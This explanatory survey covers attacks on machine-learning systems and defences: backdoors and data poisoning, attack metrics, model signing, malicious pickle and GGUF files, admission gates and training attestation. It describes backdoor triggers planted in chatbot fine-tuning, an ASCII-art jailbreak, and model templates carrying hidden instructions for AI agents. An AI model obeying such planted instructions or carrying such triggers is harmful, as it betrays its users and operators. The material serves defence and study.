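# Defending neural networks against adversarial and backdoor attacks with certification, supply-chain security and continual evaluation

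## The attacks, and the points at which a defender can act

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. The field predates today's neural networks. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace it to the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that a spammer could get past a statistical filter by slightly rewording a message. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, date the first known attack on training to 2006. It targeted software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Around 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misread it. The first backdoor attacks followed in 2017. A backdoored network behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its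 input.

The 2025 work by Vassilev and colleagues is also the field's common vocabulary. It is the current final edition of a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It sorts attacks by the type of system (predictive, such as an image classifier, or generative, such as a chatbot), by the stage of the model's life, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Each class of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, so that two teams can check that they mean the same thing. Use of the taxonomy is voluntary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) is the first public draft of the next edition and is open for comment until December 18. The draft concentrates on agents, which are systems that take actions as well as give answers, and NIST (2026) now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where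 the earlier edition had "AI".

### How a network learns, and three ways to make it fail

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. To train an image classifier, a developer feeds it labelled photographs, measures how far each answer is from the label, and uses an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer freezes the weights and releases the network, and users give it new photographs. Language models are first trained in much the same way, but to predict the next fragment of text. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, often including people's ratings of the model's answers. Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following, and a reviewer cannot read a few billion weights the way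 they would read a suspicious program line by line.

An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attack doesn't change the model's weights. In one demonstration, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a sign classifier misread them, though a driver would still have read them easily. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden term but complies when the user makes the same request with the term drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters.

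Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. If someone slips photographs of one employee, labelled with another employee's name, into the training set of a face-recognition system, the network will learn the wrong name for that face. The best-known example in a language system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that kept learning from its conversations. Users poisoned it within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

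A backdoor (also called a trojan) is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. BadNets (2017), the standard image example, added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The resulting network classified ordinary images correctly but assigned any image with the patch to the chosen class. In a chatbot, the trigger can be a word or phrase. An attacker who corrupts the human ratings used in fine-tuning can make the model comply with any request that contains it.

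Poisoning is a method that can result in a backdoor, but either can occur without the other. Tay's users poisoned it without any trigger, and an attacker can install a backdoor without touching the training data. A backdoor also requires the attacker to act twice, once to implant the behaviour and again to present the trigger. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or users would stumble on it and grow suspicious. A normal accuracy test therefore does little to reveal backdoors, because the test set almost certainly lacks the trigger.

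### Measuring an attack

Researchers therefore report two numbers. Clean accuracy (CA) is accuracy on ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked or triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write both as probabilities. For a network f, an input x with true label y, an operation T that adds the trigger, and the attacker's target label t:

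CA = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ]

In a hypothetical test set of 200 road-sign photographs, 20 show speed-limit signs. The attacker wants the network to label every sign with a yellow square on it "speed limit". The network labels 188 of the unaltered photographs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 188/200, or 94%. The tester then adds the yellow square to the 180 photographs of other signs. The network labels 171 of these "speed limit", so the attack success rate (ASR) is 171/180, or 95%.

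Leaving out the 20 real speed-limit signs matters because otherwise a flawless network with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% just for reading them correctly. The formula Abbasi and colleagues give includes them, since it covers the whole test set.

Now suppose a defender repairs the network. It then classifies 9 of the 180 triggered photographs as "speed limit" and 182 of the 200 clean ones correctly. The repair has cut the ASR from 95% to 5% and reduced clean accuracy from 94% to 91%. Evaluating a defence requires both figures, because a network that labels every photograph "stop" would have an ASR of zero here but would be useless.

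### Through data, code or weights

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and distinguishes three ways an attacker can install a backdoor.

Training data is the easiest route for an attacker, who may never need access to the developer's machines. Developers of large models gather text and images from all over the internet, including some sources that anyone can add to. The attacker usually controls only a small fraction of the examples, called the poisoning rate. For example, 50 altered photographs in a training set of 10,000 make a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

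An attack through code changes the training program or a library it uses, so the model can be compromised even when the dataset is clean. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates only the randomness used during training to make the network worse at recognising chosen classes.

An attacker can change a model's weights directly after training, by editing the finished file or by publishing a tampered model for others to download. Abbasi and colleagues point out that such changes may leave no trace in the training data and can survive later fine-tuning or compression. Screening data does not help against these changes, or against the hardware attacks that Abbasi and colleagues also review, in which flipping a single bit in a device's memory activates or implants the backdoor.

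In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker alters an example and changes its label, for instance by adding a yellow square to a photograph of a stop sign and labelling it "speed limit". Anyone who compared the photograph with its label would see the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the example but the label stays correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but they suit situations where the attacker doesn't control the labels. In malware detection, for example, anybody can submit a file to a threat-sharing service, and antivirus engines then assign the label. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had tested the vast majority of defences only against dirty-label attacks.

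### What a defender can see, stage by stage

While data is being collected, the defender can in principle look at every example and record where it came from, but the amount of data makes this hard. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data, far more than people could read. There is also no model yet whose behaviour the defender can examine, so the defender usually doesn't know what a trigger would look like.

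A defender can see the most during training. Whoever runs it has the data, the code, the settings and the weights as they change, and can alter the procedure to reduce the effect of bad examples. However, they do not know whether the data is poisoned.

The defender loses much of that view when the model is released. A developer may publish the weights as a file or keep them on its own servers and sell access. Someone who downloads the file can examine every weight, but typically has no training data and only the records of the training run that the developer chooses to provide. Abad and colleagues describe this as a worst case for the defender, because the attack has already succeeded.

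During use, the defender finally has a chance to see the trigger, mixed in with ordinary traffic. A filter at this stage must classify each input within the time a user will wait for an answer. With language models, the defender has to watch both what the user types and the documents and web pages that many applications feed to the model. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker who controls one of those pages can plant instructions in it.

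Updating a model starts the cycle again, and the record of real attacks suggests that this stage deserves more attention than it gets. Vassilev and colleagues list three documented poisoning incidents: a campaign that sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, a set of near-identical ransomware samples that led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that ransomware family, and the poisoning of Tay. In all three, the attackers prepared their material after the system was running and counted on its operators to keep training it on new data.

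Research is spread unevenly across the points at which a defender can act. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% work on the finished model and 33% work during training. Defences that act before training, together with hybrids that combine stages, make up less than 5%, and less than 1% cover every stage. The reviewers think this neglects the points where defence is more effective. That may well be right, but the imbalance has a practical reason. A growing number of organisations deploy models that somebody else trained, so their defence starts with the finished model.

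### Three defenders

How much of this a defender can do depends mostly on how they obtained the model. A company might train a network from scratch, download a model and fine-tune it, or rent a model through an interface, sending inputs and receiving answers.

| Kind of defence | Trains from scratch | Fine-tunes a downloaded model | Rents through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check where data and model files come from | Yes | Yes for its own data and the downloaded file; original data only if disclosed | Only what the provider discloses |
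| Get evidence of how the model was trained | Yes, at first hand | First hand for the fine-tuning; otherwise from the publisher | Only from the provider |
| Screen training data, or limit what poison can do | Yes | Fine-tuning data only | No |
| Train the model to withstand altered inputs | Yes | Yes, while fine-tuning | No |
| Inspect and repair the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
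| Attack the model as a test, and repeat after updates | Yes, with full access | Yes, with full access to the weights | Yes, by sending queries |

A company that trains a model from scratch can use every defense, but it has to pay for all of the work, and its data may still come from people it doesn't know.

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model is in a weaker position than the middle column suggests. Even if it carefully screens its own few thousand examples, the model may still contain a backdoor from its original training. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove such backdoors, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted even through additional safety training. The company therefore depends heavily on inspecting the weights and testing the model with attacks. Either method can reveal an inherited backdoor without the publisher's cooperation.

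The company that rents its model has the least control over it and has to rely on defenses outside the model. It can test the model with its own inputs, filter inputs and outputs, and ask the provider for evidence. The provider can also replace the model behind the interface, and earlier test results would then be for a different network. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing the application so that a bad output can do little damage. This advice suits all three companies, but the one that rents has few other options.

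Most published methods also require a small set of examples that the defender knows to be clean. Abad and colleagues call this a standard assumption in the literature. A company may not be able to meet this requirement if it has no data of its own, or if its data comes from the same source as the poison.

### What "certified" can mean

Vendors, auditors and researchers all speak of "certified" models, and they can mean quite different kinds of evidence.

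A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction. For one photograph of a stop sign, it might guarantee that replacing up to three training examples with anything at all could not have changed the answer. The limit, here three examples, is called the certified radius. Within that limit, the guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which is its main attraction, but it does not cover an attacker who replaces four examples. Certificates also tend to cover only some of the inputs in a test set, and Abbasi and colleagues describe certificates against backdoors as guarantees for a restricted family of triggers.

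An attestation is a signed statement that a given step produced a given file. For example, a developer might sign a record that a particular training program, run on a particular dataset, produced a particular file of weights. Anyone who downloads the file can verify the signature and detect a substitution. The attestation does not show that the dataset was safe to train on. If an attacker had poisoned the dataset beforehand, the model would have a backdoor even though the attestation was accurate.

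A test result, like the ASR of 5% in the road-sign example, is a measurement that covers only the triggers the tester tried. Most knowledge about defences comes from such measurements because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in modern cryptography, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. Vassilev and colleagues add that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

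An auditor's certificate of compliance with a management standard is even further from certification in the mathematical sense. Tekeste and colleagues class such standards as governance, which requires an organisation to validate and enforce robustness but gives no direct technical assurance that the model is robust. A buyer who is told that a model is certified should ask which predictions the guarantee covers and up to what limit. If the vendor can't answer, the claim is based on a signature, a test or an audit.

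## Checking where data and model files come from

An attestation is only useful if somebody checks it, ideally before the dataset, model or software package it describes enters an organisation's systems. The number of packages to check can be large. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) chose 48 open-source projects that could together make up a working AI system and traced the software each one needs. The projects directly name 4,664 packages, whose own requirements lead to 11,508 packages. For every line of code an operator chooses, nearly four more come with it.

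### Hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single weight or pixel produces a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with a matching hash. A company that knows the correct hash can therefore download a model from anywhere, compute the file's hash and reject the file if the hashes differ.

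Hashes are especially useful for datasets that consist of links. Some of the largest image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names have expired, and a new owner can put a different picture at the old address, where it is paired with the original caption. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research by Carlini and colleagues that put the cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset at $60. They also cite an experiment by Carlini and Terzis in which tampering with 0.01% of the training examples was enough to install a backdoor.

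The compiler of the list can defend against swapped pictures by recording a hash of each picture. The developer's download program then recomputes each hash and discards any picture that doesn't match. This also discards harmless pictures that a website has resized or compressed again, so the developer loses some good data, and loses more as the list ages. Alternatively, the developer can keep a private copy of the pictures and use data-management tools such as DVC and lakeFS to tie each training run to a fixed snapshot of that copy. Neither approach helps if a picture was already poisoned when the compiler listed it, because the recorded hash is then the hash of the poisoned picture.

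### Signatures and short-lived keys

If a website shows a model's hash next to the download link, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the file with a private key and gives out the matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the private key's holder signed the file and that it hasn't changed since.

Key management has been the weak point of this scheme, since publishers lose their keys, leak them or never share the public half. PyPI (2024), the main public index of Python packages, reviewed its historical signatures and found many that neither the index nor its users could verify.

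Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys altogether. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes its central idea as a temporary key tied to a login that the developer already has. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has adapted the system to machine learning. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first full version of its tool in April 2025. Signing a model this way takes five steps:

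1. The tool hashes every file in the release and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
3. The developer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. The tool signs the list of hashes and throws the private key away.
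5. It enters the signature in a transparency log, which is a public record that nobody can quietly edit afterwards.

To verify the model, the user's software recomputes every hash, checks the signature and the log entry, and compares the account in the certificate with the one the user expected. Without that comparison, the other checks would provide almost no protection, because an attacker with an account can also produce a valid signature. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires both the expected identity and the login provider.

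If an attacker breaks into a developer's account and signs files in the developer's name, the forged signature appears in the public log, where the developer may notice it. PyPI adopted a log partly as a safeguard in case attackers compromise a project or the index itself.

A model release usually contains other files besides the weights, such as a tokenizer (which defines how to split text into tokens), configuration files, and templates that wrap the user's message in further text. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers the hashes of all these files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) reports that signing only part of a release leaves the behaviour of the deployed system unprotected, so publishers should sign the whole release.

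Few publishers sign their files. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites earlier findings that about 4% of PyPI projects listed a signature in 2016, and a 2023 study that found signing was also rare on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. Signing has since become more common for software packages. According to PyPI (2025), 17% of the files uploaded that year came with an attestation. Newer figures for model hubs are hard to find.

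Even where signatures exist, users may not check them. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking those signatures at download is still a manual step. If nobody runs the check, a server will load a tampered model.

### Statements about how a file was made

A signature alone ties a file to a publisher but doesn't show how the publisher made it. Two related standards, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), add that information. in-toto defines a common format for signed statements about a production step. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) explains that each statement has a subject (the file, identified by its hash), a type, and a set of claims. SLSA specifies which claims to make about a build, including who or what ran it, the instructions and settings, and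 the hashes of everything that went into it. A buyer who reads such a statement can see, for example, that someone used an unapproved version of the training program. SLSA also grades build systems by how hard they are to tamper with.

An AI bill of materials lists what a model contains or depends on, such as datasets, base models and software libraries. It is mainly useful when someone later discovers a problem with one of these components. For example, a company with complete bills for its models can look up which ones used a poisoned dataset instead of having to ask around. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were both first used for inventories of ordinary software. Developers usually fill in the bill themselves, although tools such as AIBoMGen can generate one while the model trains.

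All these documents share a weakness. Kainan and Hershman, who work for a company that sells supply-chain software, point out that a valid signature on a statement does not show that the statement is true or complete. For example, a developer can validly sign a false bill of materials.

### Files that run code when loaded

Loading some model files can run an attacker's code before the model processes any input. Many PyTorch models come as pickle files, which use Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can include calls to other programs on the machine. This is an ordinary software attack, separate from a backdoor in the weights, and it can steal passwords even if the model works perfectly.

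Safetensors is a safer format that stores only arrays of numbers and a short description of their layout, with no code to run. Its loader also rejects any file with space left over after the last array. Converting a model to Safetensors therefore removes the risk of running malicious code when loading the weights, but it does not change the weights, so a backdoor in them would survive.

The other common defence is a scanner, which searches a file for suspicious instructions without loading it. Hugging Face shows the results of several scanners on its model pages. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) cite research in which carefully disguised pickle files got past current scanners. Their own results suggest that developers using flagged models anyway may be a bigger problem. They searched public code for references to 16,977 Hugging Face models that one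 scanning database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, and more than 5,000 code repositories referred to a flagged model. One sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads appeared in 449 repositories, and developers had fine-tuned 24 further models from it.

A scanner can be wrong to flag a model, and a reference in code doesn't prove that anyone ran the model. Nguyen and colleagues also examined how code in 1,156 Python files handled the flagged models. The recurring patterns they extracted showed no sign that developers checked where a model came from or cleaned it before loading. Developers often relied on permissive default settings or switched the protections off.

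Attackers use public model hubs. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024, researchers disclosed roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

A more recent case shows that moving away from pickle doesn't end the problem. GGUF is a popular format for running language models on personal computers, and loading a GGUF file does not run code the way loading a pickle file can. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The title slightly overstates the number of victims, since one person can download a file several times. Two of the models had a Windows trojan hidden in a part of the file that loaders ignore, and a template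 that made the model ask users to run it. The other three had templates with hidden instructions aimed at AI agents. Five models is a tiny proportion of the total, but it includes only what one researcher's scanner could recognise.

Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick. KIberblick then found one of them still available on Ollama, another distribution service, where it had 173 downloads. It identified the copy by its hash, without downloading the model. Once someone has found a bad file, others can use its hash to recognise exact copies anywhere. Requiring signatures would have helped only users who also insisted on a publisher they already trusted.

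### One model's path through an admission gate

Most of these checks are separate tools, and an engineer in a hurry can skip any of them. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a single control point, called a promotion gate, that every outside file would have to pass through before entering a training, fine-tuning or deployment environment. The gate allows, quarantines or blocks each file and records why.

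Publishers would supply two sets of claims with a model. Training claims cover the data, code, software versions, settings and hardware used to train it. Release claims cover what the recipient needs to know to use it safely, including the file format, any embedded code, scan results and the permissions the model requires. Each set of claims identifies the model by its hash, so a publisher cannot reuse a good model's claims for a bad one.

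Tan and colleagues illustrate the gate with a team that downloads a model and its tokenizer from a public hub for fine-tuning. The model has no signature, and its format allows code to run when it is loaded.

The gate first checks the file's format. This catches the unsafe file whether or not it contains malicious code, so it helps against disguised code that a scanner would miss. The gate then looks for signatures and in-toto statements. A signature would have let the gate detect whether the file had been altered after release or signed by the wrong publisher. This file has neither a signature nor a statement to verify, so the gate records that the evidence is missing.

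A static scan then extracts and examines any scripts and metadata without running them. It can catch known kinds of malicious code and packages that break the organisation's rules. The gate quarantines the model because there is so little evidence about its origin. The team can see in the record what would fix the problem, such as repackaging the model in a permitted format or getting provenance from the publisher.

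An organisation with the right tools can also load the quarantined model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm, and monitor its behaviour. A model that starts unexpected programs or tries to contact an outside server while loading is probably malicious, and the gate would block it. This can catch malicious code that the scan missed because it was well disguised. Tan and colleagues make the sandbox optional because building a robust one takes a lot of engineering.

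Suppose instead that the publisher responds to the quarantine by converting the model to Safetensors and signing it. The gate would now admit the model, because the format is safe, the signature is valid, and neither the scan nor the sandbox detects a problem. But any backdoor in the original weights would survive the conversion, and loading the file in a sandbox is unlikely to trigger it. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks and static scans cannot rule out backdoors. Finding one requires inspecting the weights or testing the model's behaviour. As a partial safeguard, they recommend running even admitted models with few permissions and limited network access, so that a bad model can do less damage.

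*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a short position paper with no measurements yet. It proposes testing the gate on compromised packages, malicious hub files and backdoored models, and measuring delays, false alarms and how often staff grant exceptions. The exception rate may be the most important of these measurements. Few publishers sign their models, so a strict gate would probably quarantine most of what a team downloads from a public hub, and people who have to approve exceptions all day tend to stop reading the requests.

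### What governments recommend

Government guidance now covers much the same ground. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* is a joint document that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued in March 2026 with Australia, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies. It advises organisations to:

- require a bill of materials for AI systems and keep it up to date
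- quarantine outside data on isolated machines and test it before use
- verify hashes and signatures on data, models and software
- prefer file formats that cannot run code, which it says rarely have significant downsides
- keep a register of approved model versions and test each new version before adding it.

The guidance warns that hashes and signatures only check that a dataset matches what its source published, so they miss any changes made before publication. It also says that it is hard to verify how well many AI security tools work, and tells readers to assess the tools for themselves.

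The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has joined the NSA and FBI in issuing guidance on AI data (Digital Watch, *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance*). This guidance is separate from the March document, which CISA did not help issue. It was published on 22 May 2025 and makes ten recommendations, mainly for government agencies and private operators of critical infrastructure (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). The data supply chain is one of the three main areas of risk it covers.

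### Why a valid signature is not enough

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but someone may have poisoned the model before the publisher signed it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model there. The cluster's own systems then sign it, so every attestation is valid. A similar attack hit ordinary AI software in early 2026, when attackers compromised the system that builds LiteLLM, a widely used package, and published a version that stole cloud credentials. Its signatures were valid because the legitimate build system had produced it.

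An independent party can also check ordinary software by rebuilding the program from its source code under the same conditions and comparing hashes. If the published program contains something extra, the hashes differ. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this doesn't work for trained models, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights. Tiny differences in rounding and in the order of calculations build up over millions of steps. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model, and users have to trust whoever signed the statement about the file instead. The March 2026 guidance recommends reproducible builds for models, but this advice can't apply to the training run unless developers find a way to make training repeatable.

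Cesarano and Monperrus call this the verifiability gap and identify three others. One is the versioning gap, in which the parts of an AI system depend on each other in ways that no software enforces. For example, a search index works only with the model that produced its entries, but nothing prevents an operator from updating the model and keeping the old index. A company that rents a model may also be unable to return to the earlier version after the provider replaces it.

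Bad components in AI systems tend to go unnoticed because the system continues to give plausible answers, whereas a broken software package usually produces an error message. Operators would need to record which version of every component produced each answer, which ordinary monitoring of speed and error rates doesn't do.

The traceability gap concerns which models and datasets a model was made from. Developers merge several models into one, or train a small model to imitate a large one, so a model can derive from several others owned by different organisations. Cesarano and Monperrus say that SLSA and in-toto cannot yet represent these relationships properly. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found over 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images and captions. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but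 no system linked the dataset to those models.

Part of the verifiability gap looks easier to close. People who run a model on their own computer usually run a quantized copy, in which somebody, often a volunteer, has rounded the weights to fewer bits to save memory. The developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover this copy. A signature from the volunteer wouldn't be enough either, since a dishonest volunteer could add a backdoor and then sign the copy.

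Unlike training, quantization can be repeatable. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none contained enough information for an outsider to rebuild the quantized file exactly. They then tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four repositories that had disclosed most of their inputs. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe for each part of the network, seven of the eight matched the published files exactly. They also found one compiler setting that gave identical output on every type of machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality, but it isn't the default in the software most people use.

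Cesarano and Monperrus consider it most practical to split the production of a model into steps and check every repeatable step by hash. Preparing the data, saving the model and quantizing it could be checked this way, but the training run would need some other kind of evidence.

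## Getting evidence of how a model was trained

A company that downloads a model usually has to trust the publisher's account of how it was trained. *ExclaveFL* (2024) calls this reputational trust, and gives the example of OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, which describes "rigorous filtering" of the training data. Nobody outside the company can check this claim. An outsider could repeat the training of an open model, but this might be very expensive and would not produce the same weights because of the rounding differences described above.

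Researchers have developed four ways to give an outsider evidence of how a model was trained. In each, a trainer makes claims about a training run, and a verifier who did not watch the run checks them.

| Approach | The record | Who can check it | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled platform | Signed hashes of the data, settings and finished model | Anyone with the platform's public key | The platform's operator |
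| Trusted hardware | A hash of the training program, signed by the chip | Anyone who knows what the hash should be | The chip's manufacturer |
| Transcript | The data, the settings and regular copies of the weights | An auditor with access to all of these | Statistical tests that can miss small changes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Fingerprints of the data and weights, and a proof for each step | Anyone, without seeing the data or weights | Cryptographic assumptions and the proving software |

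### A platform that watches the run

The simplest arrangement is for a third party to run the training. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform to which a developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container while recording the software environment. It then hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto statement and a bill of materials that contain the hashes. A buyer can check the signature and confirm that the model they received came from that run.

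Generating the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The training jobs were small and ran on a machine with one consumer graphics card. Hashing a web-scale dataset would take longer.

The platform's main drawback is that developers cannot run their own code on it, because anyone who could might also falsify the record. They have to choose from workflows that the operator has approved, which so far cover only classification and regression on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library. Anyone who wants to train a language model or try a new training method has to wait for the operator to vet and add a suitable workflow.

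The verifier also has to trust the operator completely. Someone who stole the platform's signing key, or broke out of the container during training, could produce a false record with a valid signature. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. That might work for a bank's credit model, but a leading AI company is unlikely to hand its data and weights to an outside platform.

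### Hardware that attests to what it ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When a program loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed training program. To cover the data, the program must also hash the dataset it reads and include that hash in the record. AICert, one of the systems that Vandendriessche and colleagues review, links the settings, dataset hashes and final weights in roughly this way.

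Until recently, TEEs were mostly a feature of ordinary processors (CPUs), while large models train on graphics processors (GPUs). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says full training inside a CPU's protected area is often impractical. NVIDIA has now extended the protection to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, on Blackwell chips, the CPU and GPU each produce a signed report, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the reports pass verification. The links between the chips are also encrypted.

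*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a language model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. Those figures are for answering questions, and the slowdown may be larger for training across many machines, which moves far more data between chips. Such training is also harder to attest to. *Atlas* (2025), which describes a system that records a model's history using Intel's TEE, leaves coordinating the attestations of several training machines to future work.

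The trainer can also train the model outside the TEE and use a TEE to check parts of the run. In AFTune, described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a provider fine-tunes a model on ordinary GPUs and divides the run into blocks. It stores the model's state at each block's boundary and sends the customer a hash of that state. The customer can later pick some blocks, and a CPU's TEE re-runs them and compares the results. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, this adds 11–36% to the training time. For a model with 14 billion weights, the provider must also store 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

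All these systems rely on the manufacturer to design the chip well and keep its keys safe. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that Intel's TEEs have a history of side-channel vulnerabilities, which let an attacker infer secrets from signals such as timing.

### Re-running part of the training

AFTune's random checks need a TEE mainly to keep the provider's model private. A verifier who is allowed to see everything can rerun parts of the training directly. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, introduced this idea, originally to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer keeps a transcript containing the training data, the order in which it was used, the settings, and a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) saved at regular intervals. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps from the first to the second, and compares the result with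 the second.

An honest trainer's result will usually differ slightly from the verifier's, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a GPU splits each long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and different GPUs combine the pieces in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that Tensor Cores, the units that do most of a modern GPU's matrix arithmetic, accumulate sums internally in their own ways.

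The differences can grow quickly. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites research by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. Restarting from each checkpoint keeps the drift small, but the verifier still has to decide how close is close enough. One measure compares the gap between the two results with the distance the weights moved:

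error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

Here W₀ is the first checkpoint, W is the trainer's second checkpoint, and Ŵ is the verifier's own result. If both runs moved the weights a distance of 10 and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. A strict limit on this error would reject honest trainers who used different hardware, but loosening it could let forgeries pass.

Critics soon showed that proof-of-learning leaves enough room for forgery. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes how an attacker can take someone else's finished model, invent the checkpoints and adjust the data to fit them, using fewer resources than honest training. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains that a forger can swap some training examples for others that change the weights in almost the same way, so a transcript that passes verification may list the wrong data. In *Proof-of-Learning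 is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang and colleagues, including Jia, the lead author of the original proposal, reported further weaknesses. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

### Checking which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) keeps the transcript but makes it harder to forge. The trainer hashes every training example and combines the hashes into a seed that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example produces a different seed, and so different starting weights and a different order. A forger can therefore no longer choose convenient starting weights or design examples to fit a particular checkpoint.

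They also found a cheap way to check every checkpoint without re-running anything. A network does slightly better on examples it has just trained on than on similar ones it has never seen. For an example d and weights W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

where the loss is the model's prediction error. For honest transcripts, M was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on d. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Testing 1% of the examples was enough to expose checkpoints that an attacker had made by blending two real ones. The new checks add about 1.3% to the computing cost of the original training, before any re-running.

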